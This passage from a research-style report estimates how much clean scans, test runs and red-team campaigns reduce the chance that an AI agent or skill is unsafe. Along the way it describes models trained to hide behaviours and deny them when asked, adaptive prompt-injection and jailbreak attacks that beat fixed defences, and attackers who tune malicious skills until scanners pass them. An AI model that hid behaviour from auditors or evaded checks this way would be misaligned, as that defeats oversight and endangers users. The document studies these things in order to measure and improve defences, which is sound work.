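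*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked directly. An AI investigator audited the models with various tools, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Behaviours taught through artificial documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing also made audits harder.

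*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used some of these models to test an auditing method that retrains a limited part of a model to bring out hidden behaviour. The researchers first checked whether the planted behaviours were present. A model qualified if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of 13 models qualified, and the method worked on all 7.

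Seven successes out of seven give a 95% upper limit of 35% on the miss rate. If the method also cleared 90% of sound models, a clean audit would lower a 5% starting probability of a hidden behaviour to about 2% or less. This estimate applies only to behaviours as pronounced as those in the seven models. Leaving out the other six models was reasonable, just as testers set aside mutants that change nothing, but a real hidden behaviour could be as faint as theirs.

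Detection rates in AuditBench varied with the technique used to train in the behaviour, which makes any of these rates hard to apply to a new model. If a harmful goal arose by accident in ordinary training, nobody would know whether it was more like the behaviours that are easy to find or the ones that are hard to find.

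## Estimating what every check has missed

Results on planted faults apply only to faults someone thought of planting. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed, and testers can borrow two of their methods. The Good-Turing estimate uses repeated runs of one test, and capture-recapture compares the findings of two scanners.

### Behaviour that appeared only once

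Suppose the company runs its agent on 2,000 release tasks and sorts the runs by what the agent did, such as asking for approval, repeating a failed test or cancelling the release. Fourteen kinds of behaviour appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

**chance that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ runs**

which is 14 ÷ 2,000, or 0.7%.

This works because comparing the next run with the earlier ones is like comparing any one of the 2,000 runs with the other 1,999, as long as the runs are independent and the tasks all come from the same source. For 14 of the 2,000 runs, the behaviour appears in none of the others, so the next run should show new behaviour about as often.

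According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzers. In his example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. Each path through the library's code counted as one kind of behaviour.

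| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimate shows that discoveries had become about nine times rarer, although a tester who looked only at the bottom row would think they were speeding up.

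AFL found no crashes, but the estimate still puts an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme counts crashing on a path as a different behaviour from completing it, so the first crash would count as new behaviour. The chance of a crash therefore can't be higher than the chance of new behaviour.

If testers would have recognised any harmful run by the company's agent, the rule of three puts the rate of harm below about 0.15% after 2,000 clean runs. This limit is lower than the 0.7% figure, which covers all new behaviour and is therefore more useful as a measure of how much the tests have left unexplored.

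*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) answers an objection to this kind of extrapolation. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because nearby loads have similar effects, whereas a tiny change of input can make software behave completely differently. Böhme replies that modern estimators don't assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. Good-Turing, for example, relies on how often each behaviour appeared.

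### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the next test comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and builds later inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

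The libjpeg-turbo example shows a related problem. Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using a formula that adds

**unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)**

to the number already found. After 12 hours this implied a total of about 6,400 paths, and after 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of a week AFL had found 5,392 and new paths had become very rare. The first estimate was therefore probably too high, and the second was certainly too low.

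Correcting for adaptive testing is difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program, while the other two were, on average, more than 30 times too high. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) still describe adaptive bias as an obstacle to accurately estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach. The company can avoid the problem by choosing its 2,000 tasks at random in advance and leaving out any that engineers add after seeing something suspicious.

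Another weakness is that the estimate depends on what someone counts as a new kind of behaviour. If the company treats every differently worded request for approval as a new kind, far more than 14 kinds will appear once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that software that groups a model's outputs by wording inflates the estimate in this way, because it counts paraphrases separately. Overly broad categories are more dangerous. If "used the shell" is a single kind, deleting the wrong branch will not count as new, and the estimate no longer gives an upper limit on the chance of harm.

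A single run can also show many new kinds at once. Lee and Böhme give the example of a program whose 100th test enters a long section of code for the first time. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their correction counts the runs that contain something seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

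In tests with non-adaptive fuzzers, the corrected estimate's typical error was about a fifth of the original's. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 10,000 after about 328 minutes. The corrected estimate fell below that level after 348 minutes, while the original was still above it after 24 hours.

Most new behaviour is harmless, so even an accurate estimate can greatly exaggerate the risk. On four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, Lee and Böhme's corrected estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a new bug. A high estimate is a reason to keep testing, but weak evidence that the agent is dangerous. A low estimate is reassuring only about situations the tests can produce. Böhme gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low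 battery will never find it.

### New kinds of failure in coding agents

Researchers have used the same idea to study language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to facts that appear exactly once in training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the items a model has produced only once or a few times to estimate how much the model knows but has not yet expressed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. The company could use this version to estimate how often a release will be of a kind it has tested fewer than, say, five times.

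Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) come closest to the company's problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They assume that a developer can fix or plan for the failures that testing reveals, and estimate the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. This estimate is useful when the tests have found problems, because the rule of three then no longer applies.

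Their method also allows a tester to check the results after every session and stop as soon as they look good enough. With an ordinary 95% limit, repeated checking makes a misleadingly low figure more likely. Li and colleagues avoid this by tracking an imaginary gambler's money. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is at least 10%, the gambler starts with $1, gains 10% after each session without a new kind of failure and loses 90% after each session with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore stop when the gambler reaches $20 and rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence.

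That takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, starting from $1. A tester who fixed the number of sessions in advance would need 29, so the freedom to stop at any time adds only three sessions in this case. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, because nearly every failure is new at the beginning.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified failures, and software grouped them into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that a session would contain an unseen kind of failure was around 15%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance had fallen below 10%.

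That slow progress is partly due to how finely the study divided failures. A rate of 15% implies roughly 740 sessions with failures, or fewer than 1.5 for each of the 538 kinds. With broader categories, new kinds would have run out sooner. A company that cares about such fine distinctions should expect to need thousands of sessions, but the slow progress doesn't mean that coding agents have an almost endless supply of important new failures.

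Labelling also takes work. A version of the method that relied mainly on an automated judge needed correct labels for only 896 sessions, but it had to run 8,943. None of the versions accounts for severity, so a small chance of meeting an unseen failure does not limit the expected harm if that failure could cause unlimited damage.

### Comparing two scanners' findings

Capture-recapture gets its name from a way of counting animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. Testers can do the same with two scanners. Suppose that, across a collection of skills, scanner A finds 30 real problems and scanner B finds 20, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B finds 40% of all problems, its 20 findings imply a total of 50:

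**estimated total = A's findings × B's findings ÷ shared findings**

Together, the scanners found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different problems, which leaves 12 unseen. The calculation is the same as in error seeding, except that A's findings take the place of the planted faults.

For a single skill that both scanners passed, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it gives no estimate. But it can help estimate miss rates from a larger collection of skills. In this example, A misses 40% of problems, B misses 60%, and 24% are missed by both. A company could then use those rates to interpret a clean scan of a new skill.

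The method assumes that B is equally likely to find a problem whether or not A found it. If some problems are easy for both scanners and others are hard for both, the scanners will share too many findings and the estimated total will be too low. If the scanners look for different things, they will share too few findings and the estimate will be too high.

False alarms also inflate the total. Suppose five of the findings unique to A and five unique to B were mistakes. Removing them leaves A with 25 real findings and B with 15, which lowers the estimated total to about 31 and the number of unseen problems to about three. People therefore need to confirm the findings before applying the formula.

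### ClawHub's scanners rarely flag the same skills

On ClawHub, the scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that 35,600 of 67,453 skills had a flag from VirusTotal, static analysis or SkillSpector. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three. Capture-recapture gives implausible results on these data.

| Pair of scanners | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Estimated total of problem skills |
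|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 5,225 and 4,434 | 586 | 39,500 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 4,434 and 32,856 | 3,511 | 41,500 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 5,225 and 32,856 | 3,286 | 52,200 |

The estimates run from 59% to 77% of the registry. If two scanners flagged skills at random, they would agree only by chance, and the formula would return roughly the size of the whole registry. Koc and colleagues found that the real scanners agree only slightly more often than chance would produce. The large totals therefore show that the flags are nearly unrelated, and are not evidence of tens of thousands of hidden problems.

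Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners inspecting different things. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Among those rated suspicious, the figures were 13% and 75%. False alarms, which seemed common in the study by Holzbauer and colleagues, probably contribute too. When the same researchers compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh, 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five.

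A scanner that raised extra false alarms at random would flag different skills from the other scanners, so such low overlap doesn't show that each additional scanner covers a gap left by the others. To find out whether the extra flags are useful, someone has to judge the skills without relying on the scanners. ClawHub's automated review can't provide that judgment because it uses the scanners' results as part of its evidence.

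### An audit of skills that three scanners passed

The human review by Xiong and Zhang provides that judgement. They drew their pool of 276 skills from 61,990 on ClawHub that had a usable result from all three of the registry's scanners: a language-model scanner, a static analyzer and VirusTotal. In the pool, 122 skills had at least one flag and 154 had none. They used an archive from March 2026 to match files.

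The researchers drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills from the pool. They sampled from every combination of flags, and from unflagged skills with low, medium and high evidence of powerful capabilities. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged all 180 without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They marked 69 as needing human review and the other 111 as not. When calculating rates, the researchers weighted each skill by the number of pool skills it represented.

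The likelihood ratios in the table are not in the paper but follow from its rates.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 81.3% | 0.48 |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% | 0.82 |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% | 0.89 |

The paper's rates also imply a starting probability of about 39%. When the language-model scanner flagged a skill, it was right 67.4% of the time, which is odds of 2.07 to 1. A flag multiplies the starting odds by the scanner's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, or 0.611 ÷ 0.187 = 3.27. The starting odds were therefore 2.07 ÷ 3.27 = 0.63 to 1. The other two scanners' figures give the same answer.

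Among skills that all three scanners passed, 24.16% needed review, or odds of 0.32. Dividing by the starting odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.50 for three clean results together. Multiplying the three scanners' separate ratios would have given 0.35.

| | If the scanners made independent mistakes | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Skills needing review that all three passed | 23% | 35% |
| Other skills that all three passed | 66% | 69% |
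| Likelihood ratio of three clean results | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Probability that review is needed, from 39% | 18% | 24% |

The scanners tended to miss the same skills, so an assessor who multiplied the ratios would have been too confident.

### What the extra clean scans added

A clean result from the language-model scanner alone has a ratio of 0.48, and all three clean results together have a ratio of 0.50, so the other two clean scans added no measurable reassurance.

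The language-model scanner passed about 179 of the 276 skills, and about 42 of those, or 23%, needed review. The other two scanners flagged 25 of the 179, but only four or five of the 25 needed review, so about 20 were false alarms. That left 154 skills that all three scanners had passed, of which about 37, or 24%, needed review.

These numbers are too small to conclude that extra clean scans make a skill more suspicious. The paper gives no margin of error for the 24.16%. If we treat the 100 unflagged skills in the sample as a random draw from the 154, the true figure for the pool is probably between 19% and 29%. The ratio for three clean results would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the extra scans could have helped a little.

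The pool is also unusual. It contains less than 0.5% of the skills with three usable results, and it leaves out any created or updated after the March archive. At least one scanner had flagged 44% of the pool, which is similar to the 39% in the larger group, but the two may differ in other ways. Xiong and Zhang apply their rates only to the pool.

Reviewers could also mark a skill over concerns about privacy, money or data integrity, even if it showed no sign of malice, and another pair of reviewers might have set a different threshold. VirusTotal added little here, but its clean result could be the best evidence of the three that a skill contains no known malware.

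The company also has three clean scans of its release skill. If the scans came from the audit's scanners and the skill resembled those in the pool, the probability that the skill needs review would fall from 39% to 24%. The language-model scan alone would give almost the same figure.

### Combining clean results that depend on each other

The odds formula still works for several scans if each later ratio comes only from items that passed the earlier scans:

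**joint ratio = ratio of scan 1 × ratio of scan 2 among items that passed scan 1**

A third scan adds another factor, measured on items that passed the first two. In the audit, the language-model scanner contributed a factor of 0.48. Among the skills it passed, clean results from the other two scanners had a combined factor of about 1.05, close enough to 1 to count as no evidence.

Multiplying separate ratios can cause much larger errors when the scanners are good. If three scanners each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of problems. A shared blind spot covering 5% of problems would raise that figure to at least 5%, which is 50 times as high.

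If the company hasn't tested how its scans overlap, it should use the ratio of its strongest relevant scan and give the others no extra credit. To justify more credit, it would have to test the second scanner on problems the first is known to miss, and a good first scanner misses few. Suppose the first scanner misses 20 of 200 known malicious skills and the second catches all 20. The second's miss rate on such skills could still be as high as 14%, so the two together could miss up to about 1.4% of malicious skills like those in the test.

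## Weighing a clean scan against red teaming

Instead of another scanner, the company could add red teaming, in which people or AI systems search for failures and adapt to what they learn. A red team might try to make the release agent publish code without approval, see how it responds and change its approach. The company would then have to weigh its clean scans against the red team's results, whether or not the team found a failure.

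### How well a campaign separates unsafe agents from acceptable ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a red-team campaign by two rates: how often it produces a failure in an unsafe agent, and how often it does so in an acceptable one. The second rate isn't zero, because an acceptable agent can still fail occasionally. The two rates correspond to a scanner's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, so the odds formula becomes

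**likelihood ratio of a clean campaign = (1 − rate for unsafe agents) ÷ (1 − rate for acceptable agents)**

Kaur calls the strength of this evidence the procedure's discrimination and measures it in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the agent is unsafe. If a red-teaming campaign flags 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, a clean result multiplies those odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which is 3.17 bits. If it flags 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of safe ones, five clean campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, not to describe a real red team.

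The table compares them with Keen and Dull, the invented scanners from the first section, for a company that starts out thinking there is a 10% chance its agent is unsafe.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scan from Keen | 0.056 | 0.6% |
| Clean scan from Dull | 0.89 | 9.0% |
| One clean campaign, rates 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Five clean campaigns, rates 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.13 | 1.4% |
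| One campaign that finds a failure, rates 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| One campaign that finds a failure, rates 0.9 and 0.85 | 1.06 | 10.5% |

Both red teams break 90% of unsafe agents, so a report that gave only that rate would make them look equally good. But the second team breaks nearly every agent, so its success is weak evidence that this one is unsafe. Even an acceptable agent would survive five of that team's campaigns in a row only about once in 13,000 times, so an assessor who saw five clean campaigns should first suspect that the rates were wrong.

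A whole red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred approaches, each informed by the last. Kaur considers counting these approaches as separate trials the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again without the first operator's notes.

The number of campaigns the company needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the odds that the agent is unsafe are no higher than the cost of an unnecessary delay divided by the cost of an unsafe deployment. If an unsafe deployment would cost 100 times as much as a delay, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower. If the agent starts with a 10% probability of being unsafe, one clean campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the odds to 1 to 81, which is slightly too high. A second, independent clean campaign lowers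 them to 1 to 729.

### Finding the rates with a positive control

To learn how often its red team finds a fault that is present, the company needs a positive control, such as a model with a planted fault. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their red teams find the planted faults. Without that rate, nobody can say how much a clean red-teaming campaign should raise confidence that an agent is safe.

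Suppose ten separate teams each attack an unsafe copy of the release agent and an acceptable copy, without knowing which is which. Nine break the unsafe copy and one breaks the acceptable copy, so the estimated break rates are 90% and 10%. With only ten teams, however, the first rate could be as low as 61% and the second as high as 39%, each at 95% confidence. If both were that bad, the ratio for a clean campaign would be 0.65 instead of 0.11.

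The second rate is harder to measure because it requires an agent that is actually acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit if there is no good estimate, since this can only understate the value of a clean campaign. The first rate can overstate that value. If the company's agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, while the positive control does not, the measured rate will be too high for the company's agent.

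### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

A clean sheet can be stronger evidence than a single failure if an unsafe agent would fail often, and Kaur calculates how often that has to be. The comparison is between an agent that fails at some rate and a better one that fails half as often, on a fixed list of independent prompts. A clean sheet and a single failure are equally strong evidence at approximately

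**crossing rate = 0.69 ÷ number of prompts**

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For 520 prompts, the crossing rate is 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. If the worse agent fails more often than that, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. If it fails less often, the single failure is. The factors in this table follow from Kaur's figures.

| Failure rate of the worse agent | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
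|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides the odds of the worse agent by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Divides them by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.9 |

In the top row, even a single failure counts in the agent's favour. An agent that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so one failure suggests the lower rate. When failures are rare, a clean scan barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them.

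Evaluators may instead want to know whether the agent can produce a certain harm at all. If the harm is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, but a failure that testers can reproduce is very strong evidence that it can. The likelihood ratio for such a failure is 1 divided by the chance of a false report, so a 2% chance gives a ratio of 50. Kaur warns against comparing that 50 with the small factors in the table to argue that failures always matter more, because the table's factors apply to a different question.

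Reports of failures can be false, so a reported failure should count fully only after someone has reproduced it and agreed that it was harmful. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have got past the model's safeguards with a prompt, which is known as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

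### Attackers who run the scanner first

An attacker can often download the same scanner the company uses, test malicious skills against it, and publish only those that pass. The scanner will then miss nearly all of that attacker's published skills, however well it did on a researcher's collection. *Proteus* (2026) confirmed the problem for two skill scanners, with success rates of 40% to 90% for an automated attacker that received their feedback.

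Not every attacker will bother. If a share *a* of malicious skills come from people who checked them first, and the scanner normally misses a share *m*, then

**miss rate = a + (1 − a) × m**

The table applies this to two scanners from the comparison by Guo and colleagues, with a 5% starting probability that a skill is malicious.

| Malicious skills checked before publication | Probability of malice after a clean result from Sentry's full mode | Probability after a clean result from Cisco's static scanner |
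|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| All | 6.4% | 5.5% |

Advance checking weakens a clean result from the better scanner far more. If only one malicious skill in ten has been checked in advance, a skill that Sentry passes is about seven times as likely to be malicious as it would be if none had been checked. In the bottom row, a clean result slightly raises the probability that a skill is malicious, because every malicious skill passes and some sound ones fail.

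A good scanner still makes attackers work harder. If each draft had an independent 1.6% chance of passing Sentry's scanner, an attacker would need about 60 drafts on average. Some would give up, which would lower the share of malicious skills in the registry, and so the starting probability that a skill is malicious. But it wouldn't make a clean result on a published skill any more reassuring.

If attackers can't run a check, they can't use it to pick a version of the skill that passes. The company could keep some of its rules private, or scan the skill again with rules written after the skill was published. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) take a similar precaution with the agent test in *AgentRedBench*. They publish the software but withhold the 215 attack scenarios, partly to keep them out of models' training data.

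A scanner's measured miss rate should be more reliable for accidental flaws than for malicious skills, because nobody designs accidental flaws to pass a scanner. The main exception is when a developer or coding assistant edits the code until the warning disappears.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as a public scanner, because an attacker can try one that isn't in the set. Researchers have measured how much this matters by testing the same agents against fixed attacks and against attackers who can try new ones. Most of their tests cover hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

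In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published one of the clearest comparisons, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and British government testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%. They measured the new attacks on tasks they hadn't used to develop them. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

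Later tests also found large gaps. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on customer-management tasks, using an AI red team that revised its attacks over several rounds. VentureBeat reports that the company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, comparing a baseline with attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

| Test | Fixed attack, first round or baseline | Adaptive or longer attack |
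|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hijacking | 11% | 81% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, customer management | About 37% | Over 85% within three rounds |
| Promptfoo, jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 | 4.3% | 78.5% |

The gap isn't always so wide, and part of it comes from retrying. Dingeto and Leeney, who work at the software company StackOne, separated the effect of retrying from that of adapting to feedback on 96 attempts. Retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and adapting added another 8.3. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21. When CAISI repeated attacks without changing them, the average success rate on five harmful tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt on every task had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some tasks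 must have been much harder to attack than others.

Newer models resist known attacks very well. AI4I (2026), a research institute, made roughly 50,000 attempts with fixed templates against each of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, usually within one or two revisions. A company that ran only the fixed templates would have missed most of the jailbreaks the study found.

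Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 1,804 hijacking attacks collected from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. On coding tasks like the company's, the chance with fifteen attempts was 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security". The attacks were also written for other models. Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

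A scan's result can depend heavily on which attacks it uses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition in which people attacked 13 models. The researchers later tried a sample of the successful attacks on other models. In an extreme case, 0% of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a clean result, although competitors had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

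Adaptive tests can also overstate the danger. Anthropic notes that in its adaptive tests the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. An adaptive success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. However, most published tests of agent security use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

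### Time, skill and unreported effort

A small red team can easily find nothing, because most attacks fail even against models that can be broken. In the same competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report that between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, which would be roughly 80 attempts per person. If everyone had been equally skilled and each attempt independent, about two-thirds of the people who attacked Opus 4.5 would have found nothing. Skill was very uneven, so the share was probably higher. The researchers identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with little change, and four each came from a single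 person. Hiring only one of these testers would therefore have risked missing successful attacks.

Red teams also find more failures when they have more time, so a one-week exercise shows only what a team can find in a week. Successful attacks grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

A very large campaign has the opposite problem, because it breaks nearly every agent. Suppose an acceptable agent gives way on 0.5% of attempts and an unsafe one on 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates in the competition, and that attempts are independent. Fifty attempts would break 22% of acceptable agents and 99% of unsafe ones, so a successful attack would multiply the odds that the agent is unsafe by about 4.5. A thousand attempts would break more than 99% of both, so a success would barely change the odds. After a long campaign,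 the number of attempts needed for the first success is more informative than the fact that one succeeded.

Each failure still gives the company something to fix. It can also be more dangerous than you would expect from its rate, because an attacker can reuse the attack that caused it. For the Claude and GPT models in the competition, at least half of the sampled attacks worked again on the model they had broken.

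Developers often don't report how hard their red teams tried. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models, dated 2023 to 2025, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on each other. In a newer comparison of three developers, VentureBeat found that only one had published how attack success grew with repeated attempts.

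A red-teaming report that omits how much testing was done can hide a serious bias. Suppose a developer runs five independent campaigns, each with a 0.9 chance of finding a problem in an unsafe agent and a 0.1 chance of reporting one in an acceptable agent, and publishes only one that found nothing. At least one campaign would find nothing 41% of the time if the agent were unsafe, and almost always if it were acceptable. The published result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.41, but a reader who thought it was the only campaign would use 0.11. The company should ask how many campaigns were run, how long they lasted, what access the testers had and how the same testers did against a positive control.

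### One clean result that fell and one that held

Dziemian and colleagues cite *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and others, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Those rates may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who could study them and adapt.

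The red teaming of Fable 5 went better, although events soon overshadowed it. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, testers from Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of hacking capabilities.

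Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release because of a government order. The government had not objected to the planned launch, according to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but then Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Anthropic says the bypass behind the order was narrow and the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass did not contradict the clean result, because the red teams had never claimed that narrow bypasses were impossible. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to them. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access on 1 July.

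The claim that held was therefore quite specific, and three days of public use is a short test of it. It may also fail later. The head of the UK institute's red team said that a few hours of access had been enough to get malicious answers to single questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team extended the method to some multi-step tasks in two more days, and had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

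### What scans do better

A scan can examine code that no attacker triggers. A red team could work for weeks without triggering a script that runs only after a failed release, but a static scanner would read it. Even the competition's 272,000 attempts were limited, because each scenario gave attackers one place to insert text and one harmful action to aim for. When Hassler and colleagues compared static analyzers with fuzzers, which, like red teams, have to run the program, the two sets of flaws they found barely overlapped.

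Scans that use fixed rules also give the same result every time. If the company scans two versions of a skill with the same rules and only the second gets a warning, the skill must have changed. Red-team results are harder to compare, since a different team, or the same team on a better day, might have found something else. The competition was too large for the researchers to test each attack more than once per model, and some attacks failed when they tried them again. Scanners that rely on a language model are less consistent than fixed rules because their verdicts can vary between runs.

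Scanning also costs less than red teaming. The competition took three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes, and its results apply to models that developers have since replaced. Gray Swan, the company that runs it, held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A small company can run a scanner every time someone edits a skill, but it can't hold a competition that often.

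Red teaming can also improve automated scans. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the data from such competitions can improve later evaluations. The company can do this by turning each failure its red team finds into a permanent test. The test will show whether that failure has returned after an update, but the company will still need people or adaptive tools to look for new failures.

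## Entering a clean scan in a safety case

The company now has a clean scan of its release skill, 520 clean test runs and perhaps a red team's report. A safety case is a document that combines such results into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering that requires the argument to make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and AI developers became interested in them around 2024.

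### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this skill is not malicious". Evidence is data, such as a scan report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part people most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between.

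For the release skill, the claim might be that the probability of malice is below 1%. The argument is that the odds formula gives about 0.4% if six statements are true:

1. Before the scan, the probability of malice was at most 5%. The evidence is the published counts of malicious skills.
2. The scanner read the whole of the installed copy. The evidence is the list of files, the log of rules and the matching fingerprints.
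3. The scanner reported no findings. The evidence is its report.
4. The scanner misses at most 7.2% of planted faults. The evidence is that it found 40 out of 40.
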